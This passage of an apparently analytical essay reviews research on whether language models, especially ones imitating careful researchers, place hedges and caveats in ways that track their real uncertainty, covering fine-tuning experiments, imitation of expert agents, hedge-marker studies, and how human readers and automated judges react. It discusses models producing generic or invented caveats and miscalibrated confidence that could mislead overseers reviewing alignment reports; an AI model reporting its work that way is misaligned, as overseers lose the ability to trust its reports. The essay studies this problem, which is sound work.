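Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the answer attached to training question *i* and *L* is the training error. In ordinary fine-tuning, the guess that minimizes *L* is the mix of answers found in the unfamiliar examples. The model makes this same guess for every unfamiliar question, whatever its content.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they gave the original model a few solved examples and recorded how much probability it assigned to the correct letter. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model on data in which the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for one copy, but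 were half B and half C for the other. The training was otherwise the same.

On new questions that were familiar, both copies favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the copy trained on evenly spread answers moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters. The other moved towards equal probabilities for B and C only, even when the correct answer was A or D. This habit reduces error during training, because guessing evenly among four letters gives 2 bits of error per unfamiliar question, while guessing evenly between B and C gives 1 bit if those are the only answers that occur.

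A second experiment, which is closer to hedging, used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. When every training question came with its correct answer, the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions came with "I don't know", it gave more "I don't know" answers instead of more wrong ones. Kang and colleagues also trained a model on just as many "I don't know" answers without tying them to unfamiliar questions. That model's answers did not vary with how unfamiliar the question was, so readers could not use its "I don't know" to tell whether it knew the answer.

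Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on longer texts by well-informed writers, namely biographies and film and book plots, then asked it about subjects of varying obscurity. It described obscure subjects in about as much detail as famous ones, but got more of the details wrong. On average, 47% of the claims in its biographies were true.

### Whose ignorance do the hedges follow?

If the same mechanism governs hedges in research, a model learns useful hedging from a researcher when she hedged on the subjects it knows little about. If her hedges are unrelated to what the model doesn't know, it learns hedging as a default tone. A researcher normally doesn't know what the model knows, so any match would be luck.

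A model that imitates a researcher could even hedge more on subjects its training data covers well than on subjects the data lacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher hedges 10% of her claims about her own experiments, which she knows thoroughly but which are missing from the model's training data. She hedges 40% of her claims about neighbouring fields, where she is less sure but the training data includes thousands of papers. A model that learned both habits would hedge 10% of its claims on unfamiliar subjects and 40% on familiar ones. Its hedges would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.25 as evidence that a subject was unfamiliar to it, and a reader who took "may" as a sign of unfamiliarity would usually be wrong.

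This extrapolates a long way from short answers by one fairly old model. Kang and colleagues also point out that many real questions are partly familiar, a case their account does not cover well. Developers can train a model to express doubt on questions it cannot answer, but the model is then learning labels fitted to its own knowledge rather than imitating a researcher.

### Habits from ordinary text

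Confident wording in a prompt lowered accuracy. GPT-3 answered 42% of a set of trivia questions correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4 was less sensitive, with 79% correct after confident wording and 82% after hedges. Zhou tentatively attributed the effect to pretraining, which exposes a model to how millions of people use hedges.

Zhou counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in a widely used training dataset's posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Expressions of uncertainty appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Expressions of certainty appeared 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who had a solution wrote things like "I think this should work for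 you".

The counts for certainty are weaker evidence of mimicry than they look, because almost the whole difference comes from one phrase, "I know", which appeared 245 times per million words in questions and 69 times in answers. Without it, markers of certainty were equally common in both, at about 34 per million words. Zhou also did not retrain a model on altered text to see whether its behaviour changed. The examples of polite hedging are more relevant to imitation, because someone who writes "I think" to soften a correction may be quite sure the correction is right. A model can learn stylistic hedging from such text long before it is trained on a paper by a careful researcher.

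In a small additional experiment, Zhou gave GPT-3 about 50 sample answers, with hedges on those to which the model had assigned a low probability. Kang and colleagues' results would support this approach of matching hedges to what the model doesn't know. GPT-3 then got 74% of its hedged answers right and 83% of its unhedged ones, so the hedges carried some information. It still placed them poorly, scoring at best 0.56 on a measure where random guessing scored 0.45. When the samples had markers of certainty instead, GPT-3's use of the markers was even less informative, with accuracy of about 80% with the marker and 79% without.

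### Copying what an expert does

Caution also includes how a model acts, so experiments in which a student copies an expert's actions are especially relevant. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-Coder, on step-by-step records of a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, doing seven kinds of office and programming work. The models acted through a harness, a set of instructions, tools and rules, which the researchers had adapted to the small model by automated search before training it.

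| Training of the small model | Success with the original harness | Success with the adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Imitating the expert | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| On-policy correction | – | 79.7% |

Imitation helped with the original harness but hurt on all seven tasks with the adapted one, even though the expert succeeded 93.6% of the time with that harness. The student had learned something, since it used a recipe for the required calculations in 76.1% of its attempts, up from 30.8%. But its planning got worse. Planning errors rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of failed attempts, according to a language model that classified the failures.

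On a payroll task, the small model originally computed the figures, checked them once and submitted them within 14 to 20 steps. In one attempt after imitating the expert, it still produced the right figures, but it opened the same view 29 times and had submitted nothing after 78 steps. Another model, Gemma, had to count a website's approved reviews. Before imitation it filtered the list and correctly reported 346. Afterwards it skipped the filter and reported the total of 351. Yu and colleagues say that Gemma copied the expert's terse habit of answering early without the competence behind it. They describe a single case, though they report the same habit on other questions about reviews.

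The payroll model checked far too much, and the review model checked far too little. A careful researcher's checking works because she can tell when a check has answered the question, and a record of her steps may not show that.

On-policy training uses situations the student itself gets into. In Yu and colleagues' version, an automated process finds the step where one of the student's failed attempts went wrong, and the expert rewrites only that step. They trained the student on about 400 corrected steps together with some of its own successes. Planning errors then made up 1.8% of failures, close to the original level. Success rose from 78.0% to 79.7%, which is a small change compared with the variation between runs, so the clearer benefit is that correction avoided the damage done by imitation.

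Something similar might work for hedges. Developers could show a researcher the imitator's drafts, instead of collecting her finished papers, and ask her to correct the first sentence that misjudges the evidence. She would add a missing "preliminary" or delete an unwarranted one, and her corrections would address the model's errors rather than her own. But a human researcher would be much slower than Yu and colleagues' expert, which was a model that could correct hundreds of attempts quickly.

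### Learning from human researchers

Working records are a more practical source of examples of human conduct. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, reconstructed the course of 599 machine-learning projects from their Git histories, which log changes to a project's code. A language model grouped the changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding an experiment or replacing a method. The people working on the projects later abandoned or replaced about 24% of these decisions, and revising a decision in this way is part of caution.

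As with the researcher's hedges, better prediction did not keep producing better choices when Gong and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a project's next decision. With more training, the model kept assigning higher probability to the researchers' actual decisions, but its own proposals stopped improving after the third pass through the data, according to a language model that scored their similarity to the real ones. Rewarding the model directly for similarity then raised the score from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4.

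The histories still contained information that the papers lacked. Gong and colleagues had a model turn 19 project histories into written advice, then gave the advice to a second model without training it. The second model's average score rose from 1.33 to 1.62, but stayed at 1.33 with advice drawn from finished papers. In two illustrative conversations, the advice from the histories also led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding out which component was at fault before trying a remedy. A careful researcher would do something similar, but the score measures how closely a suggestion resembles the project researcher's next decision, whether or not that decision was careful. Git histories also don't record the recommendations a researcher held back.

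Individual writers are harder to imitate than the ChatGPT results might suggest. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five writing samples from an ordinary person to imitate. An automatic detector classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations of Reddit and blog posts as human, and about 17% of its imitations of emails. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that several models kept a recognisable style of their own, while one came close to its targets partly by reusing their sentences. Both studies used prompts. Fine-tuning may work better, although the separate versions that Gu and colleagues trained for each researcher changed little. A model meant to imitate a careful researcher could therefore end up with the average hedging habits of her field instead of her own. If it reuses her sentences, it might even repeat a caveat she wrote about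 a different experiment.

### From answers and tone to caution

Some restraint transfers. Gudibande and colleagues found that as their models trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, they produced less toxic text and learned to decline in a similar way to ChatGPT. A toxic request is visible in the prompt, so a student can learn which requests its teacher declines. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports results consistent with this. In one privacy test, models trained on a stronger model's reasoning leaked information 5.12% of the time, compared with 22.36% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Yet they declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where the reason to decline is the model's own lack of knowledge. The comparison doesn't include the teacher's rate, so the students may have inherited its habit of answering such questions.

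Only some of a researcher's reasons for caution are visible to an imitator. If the description of an experiment includes "We tested one model", the imitator could learn to hedge in response, just as it learns to decline a toxic request. But if the researcher is cautious because she remembers a failed run, the results of Kang and colleagues suggest that the imitator would default to the usual tone of her papers.

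Weak evidence also differs from an unfamiliar question. The trivia questions had answers that the model did not know, whereas nobody yet knows whether a probe tested on one model will work on another. A model may know everything written about probes and still need to hedge. Training it to write "I don't know" about obscure facts would not necessarily teach it to hedge here, because it would have to recognise a gap in the evidence rather than in its own knowledge.

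## Can a reader tell empty hedging from the wording alone?

It is hard to tell from a model's wording alone whether it has learned a careful researcher's tone without her judgement. The model learns from papers by human researchers, who hedge for several reasons, and doubt about the evidence is only one of them.

### Why human researchers hedge

The linguist Ken Hyland has analysed hedges in published articles and interviewed academics about them. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), he explains that a biologist who writes "X may cause Y" may be stating exactly how far the evidence goes. She may also be protecting her reputation in case the claim turns out to be false, or showing deference to expert readers. A flat assertion leaves those readers with nothing to judge, whereas "we suggest" presents the claim as awaiting their approval. It is often impossible to identify a single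 motive behind a particular hedge.

Some hedging is conventional. A mechanical engineer told Hyland that phrases like "the data suggest" were "just conventional ways of expressing inference". A sociologist said he wanted to sound committed to his claims "even when I'm uncertain".

Hedging rates also differ widely between disciplines. In 56 articles from eight fields, Hyland counted 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words in marketing and 18.5 in philosophy, but only 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Part of this gap may reflect the evidence, because researchers who study people have less control over their variables. Hyland also attributes it to readers, who share fewer assumptions in some fields and are therefore harder to persuade. He found almost three times as many hedges in research articles as in textbooks from the same three disciplines. Here too, both the evidence and the audience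 differ, since textbooks mostly present settled claims and their authors don't need to win over experts.

A model that hedges as often as the papers in its field has matched the field's habits, but not necessarily its standards of evidence. *Writing without conviction?*, a study of 26 molecular biology articles, argues that one cannot fully understand scientific hedging apart from its social and institutional setting. A model trained only on a field's articles has little information about that setting.

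These other motives make even a careful researcher's hedges less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that doubt leads her to hedge 60% of her weak claims and 10% of her strong ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. Out of politeness, she also hedges 30% of the claims she would otherwise have stated flatly, weak or strong. She now hedges 72% of her weak claims and 37% of her strong ones, so the ratio falls to 1.9, and it would be the same for a model that imitated her perfectly.

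### Sorting doubt by its wording

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to tell real doubt from imitated doubt by wording alone. Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by experts, non-experts and language models. The experts wrote for outlets such as *Aeon*, *The Guardian* and *The New Yorker*, and the non-experts for sites such as Medium. To exclude texts written with AI tools, Bakhshi used only human texts from before November 2022. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other 75 texts, on questions drawn from the experts' topics.

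In this scheme, a "genuine" epistemic marker ties a claim to evidence or to a degree of likelihood. Examples include "probably", "may", "we measured" and "judging by the biopsy results". A "performed" marker sounds thoughtful but gives no reason for doubt, such as calling a question "deeply nuanced" or saying that the answer "depends on how one defines causation".

Bakhshi divided the number of markers in each text by its number of sentences, which gives a density ε<sub>g</sub> for genuine markers and ε<sub>p</sub> for performed ones, and combined them in two scores:

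genuine-to-performed ratio = ε<sub>g</sub> / (ε<sub>p</sub> + 1)

form-meaning divergence = ρ × ε<sub>p</sub> / (ε<sub>g</sub> + 1)

Here ρ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, such as rhetorical questions and runs of three parallel phrases. The divergence is high when a text has many rhetorical devices, many performed markers and few genuine ones.

| Average per text | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
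|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Share of texts that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

Performed markers were about twice as common in the models' writing as in that of either human group. Experts and non-experts hardly differed, so Bakhshi regards these markers as typical of model prose rather than of inexperience. Counting all markers together would not have revealed the difference between models and experts, because experts used 0.34 per sentence and models used 0.36.

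The two scores are less useful than the counts behind them. According to Bakhshi, a ratio above 1 means that genuine markers outweigh performed ones. All three groups score far below 1, yet all three used more genuine markers than performed ones. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it is so much larger than ε<sub>p</sub> that the score is little more than the density of genuine markers. Dividing each group's average for genuine markers by its average for performed markers gives about 5.0 for experts, 3.1 for non-experts and 2.1 for models, which moves the models from second place to last. The divergence score has a similar problem, because its rise from 0.009 for experts to 0.017 for models is about what the doubling of performed markers would produce by itself.

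A more serious limitation is that "genuine" describes only the wording, and Bakhshi did not check whether the evidence existed. The scheme would find a genuine marker in an imitator's "we measured a deviation" even if nobody had measured anything. The careful researcher and the colleague who hedges out of habit could both write "our results suggest that the probe may work on other models", and the scheme would find the same two genuine markers. It would also count "it depends on how one defines causation" as performed even if the next sentence gave the definitions.

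A language model labelled the markers, and Bakhshi did not formally establish whether human coders would agree with it. The prompt also complicates the comparison, because it told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, whereas the human authors had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the prompt probably reduced performed hesitancy, so ordinary model output may contain even more of it. But the prompt could also have increased it, since a model told to engage with uncertainty may write about it where there is little. This might explain some of the open endings, which occurred in 18 of the 75 model essays and only 2 of the 75 expert ones. Comparing these essays with others written without the instruction would help separate the two explanations.

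The texts were also essays rather than research reports, and the models were not imitating particular authors. The results suggest that current models often mention complexity without explaining it, but they are weak evidence about any single text. Models used more performed markers than experts did, with an effect size of 0.72. This means that a randomly chosen model essay would have more of them than a randomly chosen expert essay roughly 70% of the time. Even if counting these markers identified model-written texts perfectly, it would not show that the hedges in those texts ignore the evidence.

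### Do readers notice which hedges are informative?

A reader might still sense that a caveat is empty without being able to say what is wrong with it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides a fairly direct test, because some participants read hedges in well-chosen places and others read the same hedges in poorly chosen ones.

The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one that the person cannot see. The 210 participants took that person's place. For each move, they rated how likely the model was to have picked the right piece and how confident it sounded, then said whether they would accept the move or step in. Each participant saw one version of the model's messages.

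| Version of the messages | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model's measured uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

For the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. For the fourth, they placed the same hedges according to a measure of the model's own uncertainty, which put them on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, those hedges had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, if we treat wrong moves like weakly supported claims.

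Participants rated the model's apparent confidence about the same in both hedged versions (58.5 and 56.6 out of 100), and they took both sets of hedges seriously. They accepted 87% of the 13 correct moves when these were unhedged but only 49% when they were hedged. In the version that hedged these correct moves, participants also accepted 62% of the wrong moves left unhedged, compared with 56% when there were no hedges at all. That difference is small and could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, poorly placed hedges also make the unhedged claims look safer than they are.

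The participants only judged recordings, and their choices had no effect on the game. A lab head who works with the same imitator for months might learn to discount its hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which a system's observed accuracy influenced people more than its stated confidence. But to learn this, the lab head would have to find out which claims were true, and in alignment research that may happen late or not at all.

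The best available evidence weakly suggests that overseers do not check hedged reports less closely. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 participants a moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and its reasoning. They inserted errors into most of the explanations and adjusted the wording to sound hedged, neutral or confident. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed.

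These percentages appear to include explanations without an inserted error, since the average for flawed explanations alone was higher, so some of the additional reports may be false alarms. The clearest effect was that confident wording discouraged scrutiny. Hedged wording differed little from neutral wording. The participants were judging everyday moral questions, and an expert who associates caveats with good research could react differently.

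Park and colleagues also found that participants noticed 69.0% of contradictions but only 39.4% of omissions, where the explanation skipped a necessary premise. Six models given the same task also had most trouble with omissions. A missing caveat is a kind of omission, so a reader who sees "further work is needed" at the end of a report may not notice that the researchers never mention that they tested only one model.

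### Hedges in front of automated judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that the judges of the time were bad at ignoring tone. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, then had five models mark them against a reference answer.

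The smallest Llama 3 model in the study accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but only 47.8% with them. Its rejection rate for incorrect answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. With hedges, the model rejected more answers of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart, as the gap between its rejection rates for incorrect and correct answers fell from about 42 percentage points to 35. A larger Llama 3 model was much less sensitive to hedges, accepting 94.8% of the correct answers without them and 91.8% with them. In a smaller comparison, human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

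All five judges are at least two years old, and the effect was smaller in larger judges, so current ones may do better. But a judge could still mark down a justified "preliminary" if it penalises every hedge, or mark up the colleague who writes the word by habit if it rewards hedges as a sign of honesty.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether better-placed hedges would help a judge catch errors. They ranked a model's answers by three measures of its confidence and reworded the least confident ones to sound uncertain, varying the share from none to all. If well-placed hedges helped, hedging only the doubtful answers should have worked best. Instead, hedging none or all of the answers usually worked best, and the improvement was typically below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect judgement. Rewriting explanations in a more professional,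 structured or simple style did not reliably help either.

Adding information worked better. In one method, a stronger model checked each factual claim in an explanation, and a rewrite flagged the doubtful ones where they appeared. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. For maths problems, comparing an answer with other attempts and pointing out where they disagreed raised it by 0.024 to 0.083. The judges were three language models, which Zhu and colleagues compared with only 19 students on a small set of maths problems. Judges would also be expected to do better after a fact-checker has marked the errors for them. The experiment still suggests that a caveat helps mainly because of what the writer found out before adding it.

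### Generic and specific caveats

The most useful distinction a reader can draw from wording is between generic and specific caveats. A generic caveat such as "Further research is needed" would fit at the end of almost any paper. A specific one might be "We tested the probe on one model, so it may have picked up a quirk of that model, and testing it on a second model would show whether it had", which names a reason for doubt, the conclusion it affects and a way to resolve it. Participants in the puzzle experiment benefited from specific wording even without hedges, because they could compare a precise description of the piece with what they had asked for. A specific caveat likewise gives the head of a lab something to check.

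One rough test is whether the caveat would be just as true in another paper in the same field. If it would, readers learn little from it about the strength of this paper's evidence. Most of Bakhshi's performed markers would fail this test, but so would many that count as genuine, including "may" and "our results suggest".

A caveat can pass the test and still come from imitation. If an experiment's description mentions one model, an imitator can state that as a specific limitation because papers often do, without considering whether it matters. It could also reuse an old caveat or invent a plausible one. A reader can check whether the limitation is real, but not whether it was the most important one, unless they know the experiment well enough to have written the caveat. A generic caveat does not prove a lack of judgement either, since a good researcher may have thought hard about a result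 and then written "preliminary" because the abstract had room for only one word.

The distribution of hedges across a report is another clue. A writer who weighs each claim should hedge some passages heavily and others hardly at all, whereas a writer with a hedging habit may spread hedges evenly. Bakhshi measured something similar for rhetorical devices by dividing each text into windows of up to 50 words and computing

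evenness = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> K,

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of the text's devices in window k and K is the number of windows. A score of 1 means a perfectly even spread. The models averaged 0.753 and the experts 0.666.

One could apply the same formula to hedges, but Bakhshi did not. The score also depends on the length of the text. Twenty devices in twenty different windows score 0.88 in a text of 30 windows and 0.77 in a text of 50. The models had a target of 1,500 words, or about 30 windows, and the total size of the collection suggests that the human essays were longer, which could account for part of the difference between the models' scores and the human ones. Clustering hedges is also an easy convention to learn, because many papers collect their caveats in a limitations section. Evenly spaced hedges may be justified too, for example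 in a report on ten experiments that all used one model.

Both clues help a reader decide which reports to question first. A report full of generic, evenly spread caveats deserves suspicion, and the reader can ask its author, human or model, what is preliminary and what would change that. But a report has no independent record of which claims are weak, so nobody can work out the writer's likelihood ratio from it. If the careful researcher and her colleague submit identical reports on a probe tested on one model, no analysis of the text can tell the two writers apart. They would differ visibly only if the evidence changed and just one of them changed the wording.

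## Do the hedges models write track how confident they are?

Researchers can ask a model the same question twenty times and see whether its answer changes. The stability of the answers is a measure of the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how sure it is by some standard other than its wording. If the model hedges more as that confidence falls, its hedges reflect some doubt of its own. Otherwise, they are probably a habit.

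### Asking the same question twenty times

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) describe a method that later studies have adapted. A model answers a factual question, and the researchers sample 20 more answers. A second language model then judges which of these contradict the original claim.

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of further answers that contradict A) / k

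Suppose a model first answers that Barack Obama was born in 1961. A further answer of "August 4, 1961" agrees with that, and so does "I think he was born in 1961", while "Probably 1955" contradicts it. If 5 of the 20 further answers contradict the claim, the confidence is 0.75.

The judge compares only the claims and ignores the hedges around them. The invented imitator calls a finding "preliminary" in 55% of its reports, whatever the evidence. If the reports otherwise agree about the finding, the imitator's intrinsic confidence in it is 1 whether or not the word appears, so the hedge doesn't track confidence.

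This method measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that has picked up a popular mistake may repeat it twenty times and score 1. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a way to predict a model's errors, reports that measures based on repeated sampling were close to chance at detecting Llama 3.1's errors on hard reasoning problems. Drawing more samples did not help, although the same measures worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

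To compare the wording with this confidence, Yona and colleagues also give the wording a number. They define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would assign to a claim on the basis of the wording alone, and use the judge to estimate it. The faithfulness of a claim is then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

A model is faithfully calibrated when its wording is as decisive as the model is confident. A flat statement with a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6. Adding "probably", which readers take to mean about 70%, raises the score to 0.9 because it brings the wording closer to the model's confidence. A model can be faithfully calibrated and still be wrong, as long as it sounds sure of the mistakes it repeats and unsure of the others.

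### Few hedges, often in the wrong places

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt did not encourage the models to express certainty or doubt, about 5% of answers did so. Explicit requests raised this to 65%, but six of the nine models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The hedges were somewhat informative about correctness, but this comparison does not show whether they tracked the models' own confidence.

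Yona and colleagues tested whether Gemini and GPT models hedge more when they are less confident, judging confidence by how consistent a model's answers were. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their answers varied a good deal. When told to hedge if unsure, they hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge some they gave inconsistently. Faithfulness, a score for how well hedging matched confidence, was 0.52 to 0.57 with the ordinary prompt when every level of confidence counted equally. The best score with any prompt was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra.

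Yona and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline of 0.5, which a model gets by always answering flatly. That is a low bar. A model that added "probably" to every answer would have a constant decisiveness of about 0.7 and would score

1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.71,

slightly more than the best model in the study. Calling every claim a toss-up would score 0.75. A writer who hedges everything out of habit can therefore get a respectable score without judging anything, because the average rewards moderate wording. The weak correlation that Yona and colleagues found between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence that the hedges were misplaced.

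### Could a model have a code of its own?

These comparisons assume that a model means by "perhaps" what people mean by it. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever it is nearly certain. Readers would misunderstand the word at first, but they could learn what it meant if the model used it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent use in 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama. They used 11 datasets covering trivia, science exams, common sense and the detection of invented answers.

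For each marker *E*, model *M* and dataset *D*, they computed the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain the marker:

MIC(E, M, D) = (1/S) Σ conf<sub>M</sub>(s), summed over the S sentences s that contain E.

MIC stands for marker internal confidence. The confidence of each sentence was estimated from 20 further answers, subtracting 1/20 for every answer that contradicted it and 1/40 for every answer that did not address it. Sentences without a hedge formed their own group, as if "no hedge" were another marker. The table gives some results for Qwen3-32B.

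| Marker | Trivia (PopQA) | Invented answers (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) | Answerable and unanswerable questions (SelfAware) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The markers are in a sensible order within each column, but their values shift so much between columns that "possibly" in a science answer goes with more confidence than "probably" in a trivia answer. Moving from trivia to science raises the value of "probably" by 0.30, while replacing "probably" with "possibly" in a trivia answer lowers the value by only 0.16. For seven of the 13 models, the confidence attached to a given marker correlated above 0.6 with the model's accuracy across datasets. The confidence a marker indicates therefore depends largely on how hard the questions are.

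Liu and Cohan measured how well a reader could estimate a model's confidence from its hedges after learning from examples what those hedges usually meant. If the reader used the averages from one set of answers to estimate the model's confidence in new answers from the same dataset, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

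Hedges may not be useful even when the error is small. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors on new datasets, but each model's confidence was nearly the same whichever marker it used, so a reader could have guessed it without looking at the marker.

Liu and Cohan express this spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the markers' average confidence in a dataset divided by the mean of those averages. It would be 0 if every marker had the same average confidence. Their text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29 across models, but three models in their table fall below it, GPT-5 at 0.16 and the two Gemini 3 models at 0.08. If the mean is 0.8, a coefficient of 0.08 implies a standard deviation of only about 0.06. The table therefore supports their conclusion more strongly than the text does, at least for the newer models.

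A very consistent model might have little doubt to express with its markers. Liu and Cohan reply that the confidence values in each task generally ran from 0 to 1, and that the width of this range did not explain the spread of the markers. This only partly answers the objection, since one unstable answer is enough to extend the range down to 0.

### Whether a model hedges, and which hedge it picks

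Markers could still track confidence more loosely if their order stayed the same across datasets while the confidence level behind each one changed. To test this, Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence in every dataset, then correlated the rankings for each pair of datasets. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same everywhere, and 0 means the order in one dataset does not help predict the order in another. Most models scored 0.68 or more, but their rankings look this consistent only when sentences without hedges are included.

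| Model | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. Unhedged sentences can produce most of the correlation. Suppose a model has three hedges and ranks them at random in each dataset, but its unhedged sentences always have the highest confidence. The rank correlation would still average 0.6, even though the choice among the three hedges would be meaningless.

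A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but generally much less from which hedge it picks. Both claims have exceptions. When GPT-5 answered science questions, its confidence averaged 0.74 in sentences without a hedge and 0.81 in sentences with "most likely", the reverse of what a reader would expect. By contrast, among the six common hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B, "probably" and "likely" both rank above "might" and "possibly" in ten of the 11 datasets. That model's low figure of 0.27 probably comes mostly from its other markers, so a rough distinction between strong and weak hedges may hold even where finer ones do not.

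Given this evidence, a lab head reading an imitator's reports would be sensible to look first at the claims it hedges, without reading much into whether it writes "suggests" or "may indicate". If she learned how to interpret its hedges from reports on probes, she would also need to check that her interpretation holds for reports on sycophancy before relying on it there.

Larger models do not clearly do better. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the error on new datasets fell from 0.26 to 0.13, but the spread between markers also fell, from 0.24 to 0.17. Liu and Cohan tried telling four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, and this reduced the spread in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work found that the same kind of prompt brings a model's wording, as human readers interpret it, closer to the model's confidence. Such a prompt can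 apparently make hedges look better placed while reducing the differences in confidence between them.

### Hedges nobody asked for

Liu and Cohan's prompt told the models to hedge, whereas *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models added unprompted. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If wrong answers stand in for weakly supported claims, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The hedges were therefore informative, but three quarters of the wrong answers had none.

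Some of the questions left out a detail needed to answer them, such as which person or place they were about. To answer, a model had to guess the detail, much as an imitator has to guess what its researcher knew. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete questions began by stating an assumption or mentioning that something was missing. This is the more worrying result for an imitator that never saw the training runs, because the models seldom mentioned the missing detail even though the question made the gap visible.

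An answer can contain signs of error that its hedges do not convey. *Pinocchio* trains a separate model to estimate, from a question and its answer, whether the answer is wrong. Removing every hedge from the answers changed that model's score by only 0.0015, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model appears to rely on how hard the question is and on other features of the answer.

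### Putting a known uncertainty into words

A researcher who calls a result "preliminary" is usually describing her evidence, not how consistently she would repeat a claim. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, come closer to testing this kind of hedge by giving models the evidence. They showed nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, as if from a forecasting system. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The second choice resembles the researcher's hedge because a forecast of 60% can rest on a little evidence or a lot.

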